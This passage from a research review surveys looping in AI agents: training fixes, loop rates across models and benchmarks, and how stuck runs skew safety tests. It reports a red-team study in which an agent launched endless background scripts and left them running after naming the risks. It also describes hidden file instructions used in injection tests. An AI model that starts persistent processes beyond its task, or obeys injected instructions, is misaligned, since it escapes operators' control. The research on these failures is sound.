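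They then let the trained model attempt tasks that the larger model had failed. Whenever the trained model fell into a loop, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the history, worked out why progress had stopped, and took a single action before returning control. They kept the runs that eventually succeeded, and trained the model on GPT-6.1 Sol's actions and on the model's own later steps outside any loop. These examples made up a quarter of the data in this stage, and the original demonstrations made up the rest.

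The table counts runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row and the screen did not change, averaged over three passes through each test set.

| Test set | Looping runs per pass | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | 95.3 → 75.0 | 40.8% → 44.3% |
| AndroidWorld | 12.0 → 6.7 | 53.4% → 56.0% |
| AndroidLab | 15.0 → 10.3 | 59.2% → 64.5% |

AndroidWorld and AndroidLab use apps that never appeared in training, so the model did not just memorize ways out of particular screens. Still, training eliminated fewer than half of the looping runs on every test set. He and colleagues did not give a second copy of the model the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations, so some of the gain may come simply from more training.

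### Rejecting the repeated action

Chen and colleagues' method, DeLoop, takes both a bad action and a better one from the same run, without using a teacher or any information about which runs succeeded. They ran the agent on training tasks, with the scaffold compressing the history, and identified looping actions by their same-call, same-observation rule. The looping action became the rejected response, and the first later action that neither looped nor repeated that call became the preferred response.

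In the run where the agent counted clusters of online servers, the rejected action is the repeated request for an unvisited server, and the preferred action is the agent's own later step of marking that server as visited. Loops that the agent never left produced no pairs. Chen and colleagues collected 9,403 pairs from Qwen3-8B and trained on 8,000 of them. Of these, 82.6% came from failed runs, which a filter for success would have discarded.

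The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which shifts a model toward the preferred response in each pair and away from the rejected one. Call the prompt just before the loop *x*, the preferred action *y*⁺ and the rejected action *y*⁻. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.05, sets how far the model must move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the frozen copy, or when the rejected action loses it. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, so it can fall even when both actions become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops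 further.

At the start, the two copies are identical, so the loss is −log ½, or 0.69. During training, the model learned to avoid the repeated action far more than it learned to take the preferred one. The average log-probability of the repeated (rejected) action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1. With these averages, the bracket is −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9, multiplying by β gives about 4.2, and the loss is about 0.01.

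The next table compares DeLoop with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. All the models worked on the same CodeGym tasks with a compressed history.

| Training | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Imitating solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.61 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by outcome | 34.7% | 25.7% | 10.99 |
| Reinforcement learning with a loop penalty | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.39 |
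| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |

In the pairs ranked by outcome, the rejected action was a random step from a failed run, and that step may have been a good one. During reinforcement learning, the model made new attempts and lost reward for every looping action. The two methods that marked the repeated actions themselves as wrong had the lowest loop rates.

Other results from Chen and colleagues support this reading. Training the model only to imitate the preferred actions from the same 8,000 pairs gave a loop rate of 37.7%, and adding this imitation to the DPO loss gave 27.0%. In a separate test, fine-tuning a DeLoop model on solved runs raised its loop rate from 6.5% to 29.7%. Imitating even the agent's own recoveries therefore reduces looping much less than penalizing its repeats does. The preferred action still matters, though, since the loop rate was 41.9% when a random earlier action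 replaced it.

A model could also learn from another model's loops. Training Qwen3-8B on 2,331 pairs from the larger Qwen3-14B brought its loop rate to 35.0%, almost the same as training on 2,000 of its own pairs (34.5%). Training Qwen3-14B on 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B cut its loop rate from 42.9% to 9.3%. The two models belong to one family and may loop in similar ways, but the result weakens the idea that an agent must learn from its own mistakes. Clearly labeled mistakes of the right kind may be enough, even if another model made them.

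### Did the model learn to stop early?

DeLoop removed most of the loops, but Qwen3-8B solved almost the same share of tasks as before, 25.9% compared with 25.1%. Its runs were less than a third as long. An agent that gives an answer after five steps has little chance to repeat itself, so a low loop rate could mean the agent had learned to give up sooner.

Chen and colleagues provide direct evidence of earlier stopping. They took 250 points at which an agent had looped and recorded the next action of each model under greedy decoding:

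| Next action | Before training | After DeLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the looping action | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| Takes the recorded way out | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Ends the run with an answer | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Something else | 45.2% | 33.2% |
| Output the scaffold could not read | 14.8% | 17.6% |

The trained model was no more likely to take the recorded way out, but it was almost seven times as likely to end the run. The model trained with the reinforcement-learning penalty behaved similarly, ending the run at 26.0% of these points.

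A rough calculation suggests that stopping early could produce most of the drop in the share of runs containing a loop, from 57.3% to 6.1%. In the first five steps of a run, 4.1% of the untrained model's actions were looping actions. If it had always stopped after five steps, about 1 − 0.959⁵, or 19%, of its runs would have contained a loop. This estimate treats the steps as independent and ignores variation in run length. Removing the loops alone would not have shortened the runs as much as training did, because looping actions made up 24.9% of the untrained model's steps and cutting them would have left about 11 steps per run.

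The danger is clearer with more aggressive training. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.60 steps on average and solved 19.3% of tasks.

Chen and colleagues show mathematically why this can happen. Suppose that, given what is left in the compressed prompt, every action has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. If the agent makes at most ε looping actions per run on average, then the average number of actions it takes after the first compression, *W*, must satisfy

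*W* ≤ ε / δ

*W* excludes the commands for observing the task and for ending the run. If δ is 10% and the agent makes only 0.2 looping actions per run, it can take at most two of the actions counted in *W* per run on average. To take more of them without looping more, it has to become better at telling a new action from an old one, which lowers δ.

The trained model did improve in this respect. The table shows the share of looping actions among the steps that runs reached.

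| Steps | Before training | After DeLoop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| 6 to 10 | 22.3% | 4.1% |
| 11 to 15 | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| 16 to 20 | 42.8% | 25.7% |

Each row compares the same part of a run, so shorter runs can't explain these drops. The tasks that last that long may differ between the two models, however. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%, a large improvement but far smaller than the overall figures suggest.

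Stopping early was also often sensible. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its runs on these tasks, averaging 2.7 steps, while the untrained model needed 13.0 steps for the same success rate. Most of the trained model's answers were still wrong, however, so many of its runs failed sooner instead of succeeding.

Training also reduced useful repeats, meaning repeated calls that returned something new, from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps. Looping actions fell much more, from 24.9% to 2.5%, so the model did distinguish between the two.

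### Larger models solved more tasks

With Qwen3-32B, the loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The average number of steps fell from 13.54 to 8.82, a smaller cut than in the 8-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose by a similar amount, from 45.1% to 52.3%. Learning only to quit would not have raised success, so these two models must have made good use of the turns they saved or taken useful actions in place of the repeats.

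Most of this gain restored performance lost by summarizing the history. With the full history and no extra training, Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% of the tasks, slightly more than the trained model did with summaries. But even when the scaffold kept the full history, DeLoop cut Qwen3-32B's loop rate from 25.0% to 11.7% and raised its success rate from 46.3% to 51.3%.

More varied training data helped the small model too. Chen and colleagues added 4,635 pairs from household games and terminal tasks to the 8,000 from CodeGym. Qwen3-8B then looped in 10.1% of CodeGym runs and solved 30.3% of the tasks. On ALFWorld household games that it had not trained on, its loop rate fell from 55.2% to 27.6%, but its success rate stayed at about 38%. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks that supplied no training pairs, it still looped in 83.5% of runs, down from 96.5%.

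### Rewarding only correct answers

DeLoop and the loop penalty both depend on a rule for spotting repeats. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, trained a research agent without one. The agent, based on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, answered questions by searching and reading web pages. It first imitated 68,231 runs by a larger research agent, after Qu and colleagues had removed every run that repeated the same tool call more than three times. Even so, when the trained model got an answer wrong, it had often repeatedly issued the same search or returned to the same page.

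Reinforcement learning came next. For each question, the model made eight attempts, and a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else 0. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

*R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and *A*ᵢ sets how strongly training makes the actions in that attempt more or less likely. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A*ᵢ is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight get the same reward, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Qu and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the current model answered correctly at least once but not every time.

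Over 420 training steps, the average reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70. The average attempt shrank from about 18,000 to 12,000 tokens and from 30 to 24 turns, and the share of attempts cut off at the length limit fell from 28% to 2%. Qu and colleagues attribute all these changes to the agent no longer repeating searches. They didn't penalize repetition or length, but the length limit probably had the same effect. An agent that repeats a search until it reaches the limit never gives an answer and gets no reward, while another attempt at the same question may get a reward of 1.

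But they did not count the loops, and attempts could also have become shorter because the searches improved. The number of tool calls rose again in a second stage of training that used harder questions and allowed more room. The model's score on the GAIA question set rose from 55.6% after imitation to 71.3%, slightly above the 70.9% scored by the agent it had imitated.

### When reinforcement learning produces repetition

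Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RAGEN* that reinforcement learning made a model more repetitive. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on a shopping site and on simple games, including a choice between two slot machines, a box-pushing puzzle and Frozen Lake. In the slot-machine game, the model at first gave varied reasons for its choices, but after more training it wrote nearly the same phrases every time. In the box puzzle, the average length of its reasoning fell from 307 to about 90 tokens. Performance in these games improved and then collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap".

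The Echo Trap is a different kind of repetition from an agent loop. The slot-machine game has only one turn, so the agent can't repeat an action within a run. Instead, it repeats its reasoning from one run to the next. Wang and colleagues believe that training reinforced phrases that happened to come before a reward, because a reward for the final result is the same whether the agent reasoned soundly or made a lucky guess.

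The same kind of reward could help in one study and harm in the other. The best-supported explanation is a difference in how much the outcomes of the model's attempts varied. In one of the Frozen Lake experiments, the spread of rewards across attempts dropped sharply at training step 40, long before the average reward collapsed at step 90. Wang and colleagues then trained only on the starting positions where the model's results varied most. Keeping the top three quarters of these positions delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it, though the benefit was smaller with GRPO than with the other algorithm they tested. Qu and colleagues used a similar filter from the start.

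The length of the runs probably matters too. The games stopped after five turns, so repetition did little harm, while the research agent had up to 40 or 60 turns and could lose the whole reward by wasting them. The starting models also differed greatly. Wang and colleagues used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters for the games, while the research agent began with eight times as many and had already imitated thousands of searches. On the shopping site, Wang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model that did well from the beginning, and results with their basic method kept improving. Neither study varied these factors together, so their relative importance is unknown.

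Chen and colleagues found more evidence that varied outcomes matter when they rewarded Qwen3-8B for choosing the correct next action. At first, the rewards differed within only 2.7% of the groups of attempts, and the loop rate stayed at 52.7%. Partial credit and more varied sampling raised that share to 20.5%, and the loop rate fell to 32.7%. The timing of the reward made a larger difference. A single reward per run for avoiding loops left the loop rate at 47.3%, compared with 15.0% for the penalty on each looping action. This is probably because a single reward does not identify which step was the repeat.

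## How much looping remains in agents trained to act?

Most measurements of looping after training come from small open models that researchers trained themselves. By 2025, developers were also training their models to call tools before release, and several studies have counted repeated actions in models from this period. These models looped in anywhere from under 1% to about two thirds of runs, and the same model can be near both ends of that range depending on the task.

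### Repeated searches by GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash

The widest comparison is in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), which examined how far ahead an agent should plan. Four models answered questions by querying structured databases or searching Wikipedia. In the step-by-step version, the model chose one tool call, read the result and chose the next, as in ReAct. In the other, it wrote out all the calls in advance, and the scaffold prompted it again only if a call failed. A run counted as repetitive if the agent made the same call with identical arguments at least twice, regardless of the results.

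The table gives the share of repetitive runs in the step-by-step version. The first four rows cover database questions, and the last covers bundles of one to five HotpotQA questions.

| Question set | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B-A22B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 2.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| GrailQA | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 29.3% |
| WebQSP | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
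| GraphQ | 1.4% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 35.8% |
| HotpotQA | 0.6% | 0.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |

The two models on the right, both reasoning models, repeated calls more often than the other two on every question set. The reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested also looped more on mathematics problems than their instruction-tuned counterparts, although the larger reasoning models looped less than the smaller ones. But GPT-5-mini repeated calls often on only one of the five question sets, so no single rate describes how often it repeats calls.

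Gemini 3 Flash repeated itself more when searches failed more often. When the search tool used only the top document instead of the top ten, 66.9% of the model's HotpotQA runs contained a repeat. In one of these runs, the task was to find which of two film directors was also a writer and producer. The model searched for whether John Schlesinger was both, then reworded the query twice. All three searches failed, and it sent the last one again word for word. Before the third search, its reasoning included a plan to "begin by querying" the directors' occupations, as if the run had just started.

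Planning ahead removed most of the repetition. Under the normal search settings, no model repeated a call in more than 6.3% of runs. With the poorer search tool, Gemini's rate fell from 66.9% to 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to change its approach after a failure if it has to write a whole new plan than if it chooses only the next call.

But putting a plan in the prompt may not be enough to prevent repetition. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini, a chat model from 2024, on 812 web tasks. About a fifth of its actions repeated the previous one, both with and without a full plan in the prompt. Their agent still chose each action separately, while the scaffold of Otani and colleagues ran the planned calls without querying the model again, so the model had fewer chances to repeat itself.

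Repetition did not always lower accuracy. GPT-5-mini answered 59.3% of the HotpotQA bundles correctly step by step and 60.5% with a plan, despite the large difference in repetition. The accuracy gap was much larger for Gemini on GrailQA, where it scored 69.1% step by step and 84.5% with a plan. The scaffold may also have raised the repetition rates. It had the models write their calls as plain structured text because developers' tool-calling interfaces don't work for planning ahead. A model trained to act through such an interface might repeat itself less when using it.

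### Two unnamed models in a hacking test

Government testers measured looping on much longer tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries. Three of them ran the cybersecurity part, testing two open models on Cybench and Intercode, which contain 40 and 79 hacking puzzles respectively. Each agent could run shell commands and Python programs, and had ten attempts at each puzzle, with a temperature of 0.7 and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

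The report identifies the models only as Model E and Model F and doesn't describe their training, so its results can't show how much looping remains after a particular kind of training.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Same call with the same arguments, three or more turns in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Nearly the same reasoning two turns in a row | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed Cybench attempts that reached the token limit | about 81% | 19% |
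| Failed attempts in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |

The first two rows are shares of all attempts. Two consecutive passages of reasoning counted as nearly the same if more than 75% of their combined vocabulary appeared in both.

Pan and colleagues used a similar three-in-a-row rule and found loops in 18 to 31% of runs after training. Model E is within that range and Model F is below it, but the tasks and run lengths were so different that we can learn little about progress over time from this comparison.

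Some of the repeats may have been useful. In the report's example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a program three times, which in a maze or an adventure game could have been three steps forward.

One example of stalled reasoning may have a different cause. At turn 71, an agent wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, followed by the text of a "give_up" command. At turn 72, it repeated this exactly. Seah and colleagues describe this as a model caught in a loop. But a working "give_up" command should have ended the run, so the scaffold may have failed to recognize the command in the model's text, a kind of failure that would have been familiar to AutoGPT's users.

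Model E looped more than Model F but also solved somewhat more puzzles. At a temperature of 1.0, it solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, compared with 56.5% and 8.2% for Model F. As Model E's temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of different tool calls it made on Intercode increased by about 142%, but its average score fell by 39%.

### Low rates per action and high rates per run

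*WebCoder* (2026) applies a stricter test to an agent that builds websites. It counts a tool call as redundant if it has the same tool and arguments as an earlier call and the agent has changed nothing in between, so rerunning a test after an edit doesn't count. Redundant calls became more common around steps 8 to 11 of reinforcement learning, as the reward fell. By steps 12 to 14, the reward was recovering and redundant calls were down to 0.86% of the total.

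That figure is the share of calls that are redundant, so a longer run is more likely to include one. If calls were independent, a run of 50 calls would have about a 35% chance of including at least one redundant call.

A model can also loop even if it picks the right tool every time, so a test of single tool calls can miss the problem. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested a model called Jev-1.13.0 on 200 requests, each with two to four tools to choose from, and it always picked the right one. In longer tasks, it took the same action in the same situation three or more times in 44 of 134 household games (30 of those 44 failed), 64 of 100 tasks in a test called MapReader (61 of those 64 failed) and 51 of 100 cooking tasks (44 of those 51 failed).

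### Agents that start in the middle of a loop

Loop rates from whole runs reflect both how well an agent avoids loops and how well it gets out of them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the ability to get out in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They took records of agents working on web and programming tasks, selected moments when the history already contained repeated actions, and had each model write the next action at temperature zero. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether that action took the repetition into account.

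Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly failed to do so in 32.5% of these cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 33.3% and GPT-4o in 34.5%. Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected these moments, so the figures don't show how often the agents loop naturally. The judge was also fallible, agreeing with human ratings about 76% of the time on a sample drawn from all the kinds of error they studied.

Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the model with 7 billion parameters failed in 35.1% of cases and the one with 72 billion failed in 31.2%. Newer models did not always do better either, since the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in only 22.7% of cases. These results fit the suggestion from Pipis and colleagues' experiments that ability helps a model avoid loops more than it helps the model escape them.

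Missing information probably does not explain these failures. Zhang and colleagues kept only moments when the prompt contained enough evidence for a correct decision, and they discarded failures caused by a lack of specialist knowledge.

### Repeats among 6,967 mistakes

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied repetition along with other agent mistakes. They collected 2,518 runs and classified 6,967 mistakes from the runs on programming and terminal tasks. The models in those runs included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, in four common scaffolds. People marked the wrong steps, and a language model sorted them by type.

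Faulty actions made up 45.1% of the mistakes. Repeated actions were among the most common of these, along with commands that the environment rejected. Rahman and colleagues define a repeated action as one that the agent reruns "without any meaningful change" after it has failed. A separate type covers agents that kept going without getting closer to a solution, and it belongs to a group that made up only 2.7% of mistakes.

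These are shares of mistakes, so they don't show what share of runs looped. The labels for exact types of mistake are also unreliable, because two judge models agreed fairly well on the broad group a mistake belonged to (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance) but poorly on its exact type (0.30).

The judge also marked whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. Only 35% of faulty actions were new, and repeated actions usually followed from an earlier mistake, such as a false assumption about the code. This supports Yang and colleagues' suggestion that repetition is often a symptom of difficulty.

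Noticing their first mistake did not help agents much. Programming agents solved the task in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed it. In terminal tasks, the success rate was 18% for agents that noticed and 16% for those that didn't. An agent can evidently write that something is wrong and still have no better action to take, as gpt-3.5-turbo did at cabinet 1.

None of these studies measured loop rates in the strongest models of late 2026, so their figures mainly describe smaller or older ones.

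### Has looping changed form?

A search for identical calls would now miss some repetition. *CARE-PO* (2026) examines a research agent with 9 billion parameters that often sent reworded versions of earlier searches. The paper uses the term "tail repetition loop" for a run that ends with three or more near-duplicate calls. These loops often continued until the agent had used up its permitted calls and could no longer answer. A judge model labeled 61.0% of the agent's calls on GAIA questions removable, and the largest part of the savings from training came from reducing repeated calls.

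Rewording hasn't clearly replaced exact repetition. Gemini 3 Flash did both within four searches, and Model E repeated exact calls in more than a quarter of its attempts. The early counts also included similar wording, which is the basis for Liu and colleagues' 90% figure for AgentBench. Chen and colleagues found that reworded calls can be useful.

Trained agents also still sometimes plan without acting. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes a run in which a research agent announced searches for 71 turns without making one. It searched at turn 72, judged the result irrelevant, and went another 28 turns without a tool call until it reached the limit of 100. A detector that compares tool calls would find no loop, because the agent made only one call. This is one selected failure, but it closely resembles the run in which AutoGPT repeatedly wrote "Researching".

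There is better evidence that some models now give up where others would loop. METR saw a shift in this direction between GPT-4 and o1, but the difference isn't only between older and newer models. When tested in the same exercise, Model E tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, while Model F tended to quit. Seah and colleagues report that Model F often seemed to repeat itself just before giving up, so quitting may sometimes be how a loop ends.

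Looping in long runs is a newer problem, because the agents of 2023 rarely ran long enough to need summaries of their own work. Gemini models loop more when the scaffold compresses their history. Agents also still loop in short runs, as Otani and colleagues' agents did with a limit of 30 calls.

The biggest change may be that agents can now start programs that loop without them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and a chat server, using a scaffold called OpenClaw. They then tried four times to trap agents running on Kimi K2.5 in a loop:

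- An agent called Ash had to check its files until nothing changed. It waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped.
- Ash then had to write the time of each check into the file it was checking, so that every check changed the file. It started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete.
- Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code to compare. After about six minutes it sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.
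- Each agent had to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. They were still exchanging messages at least nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens.

Most of the nine-day exchange was not a loop in the sense used for agent failures, because the agents' messages added new material, including a protocol for working together. The agents were also following an instruction with no end point, and 60,000 tokens over nine days is very little.

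The background scripts are more worrying because Ash needed only a few actions to start them, so no test for repeated actions would flag the run, and a cap on the agent's steps would not stop the scripts. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running. Hou and colleagues looked for this kind of fault in developers' code, but here the agent wrote the code. Shapira and colleagues set out to cause these failures, so their results don't show how often they happen unprompted.

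### What a stuck run does to a safety test

Safety testers usually want to know whether an agent can do something dangerous or whether it will, and a loop can distort the answer to either question.

In the other part of the joint exercise, which shows how this happens with conduct, the testers gave two different models tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The table applies the testers' scoring rules to an agent that gets stuck before it does anything harmful.

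| Task | Agent passes if | Likely score for a stuck agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | it refuses outright | "Not applicable", since it neither refused nor did harm |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file contains a harmful instruction | the hidden instruction does not succeed | Pass |
| The user's request is harmless but vague or risky | it finishes safely or asks for clarification | Fail, since being unable to use the tools counts as failure |

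The same behavior could therefore get three different scores. The second is the most misleading, because an agent that never opened the file would count as resisting an instruction it never read.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets stuck before reading the file in 30 of 100 such tasks. It reads the file in the other 70 and obeys the hidden instruction in 35 of them. The tester records 65 passes, including the 30 tasks where the agent got stuck. A later version that never gets stuck but is just as easy to mislead passes only 50. It looks less safe only because it no longer gets stuck.

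When the testers in the exercise translated the tasks into Farsi, one model's pass rate on tasks about sensitive information was 8 percentage points higher than in English. Canadian reviewers read the runs and found many more failed tool calls in Farsi. They concluded that the model was less able to carry out harmful instructions, not more careful, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models improve. The cause was failed calls, but a loop would have the same effect on the score.

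Ability tests count stuck runs as failures, so looping could hide some of what a model can do. Doubling Model E's token limit to 5 million barely changed its success rate on Cybench, even though it had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. This result, together with the experiments in which blocking repeats did not raise success, suggests that looping hid little of the model's existing ability. The same may not hold for a successor, because training that reduces looping often teaches other skills too, as it did for Pan and colleagues' models.

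Faults in the test can also leave an agent stuck. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle that both models failed all ten times, the agent's machine could not download a file from the internet, although the testers could open it in an ordinary browser. In another, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend checking the transcripts and considering whether to exclude such tasks.

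Testers could do the same for loops by reporting how many runs got stuck and scoring behavior only in runs that reached the decision being tested. They could also start the agent at that decision, as Zhang and colleagues did with their frozen histories. Even models that would have got stuck earlier then have to respond to the hidden instruction. This measures what a model does at the decision, but not how often it would get that far in actual use.
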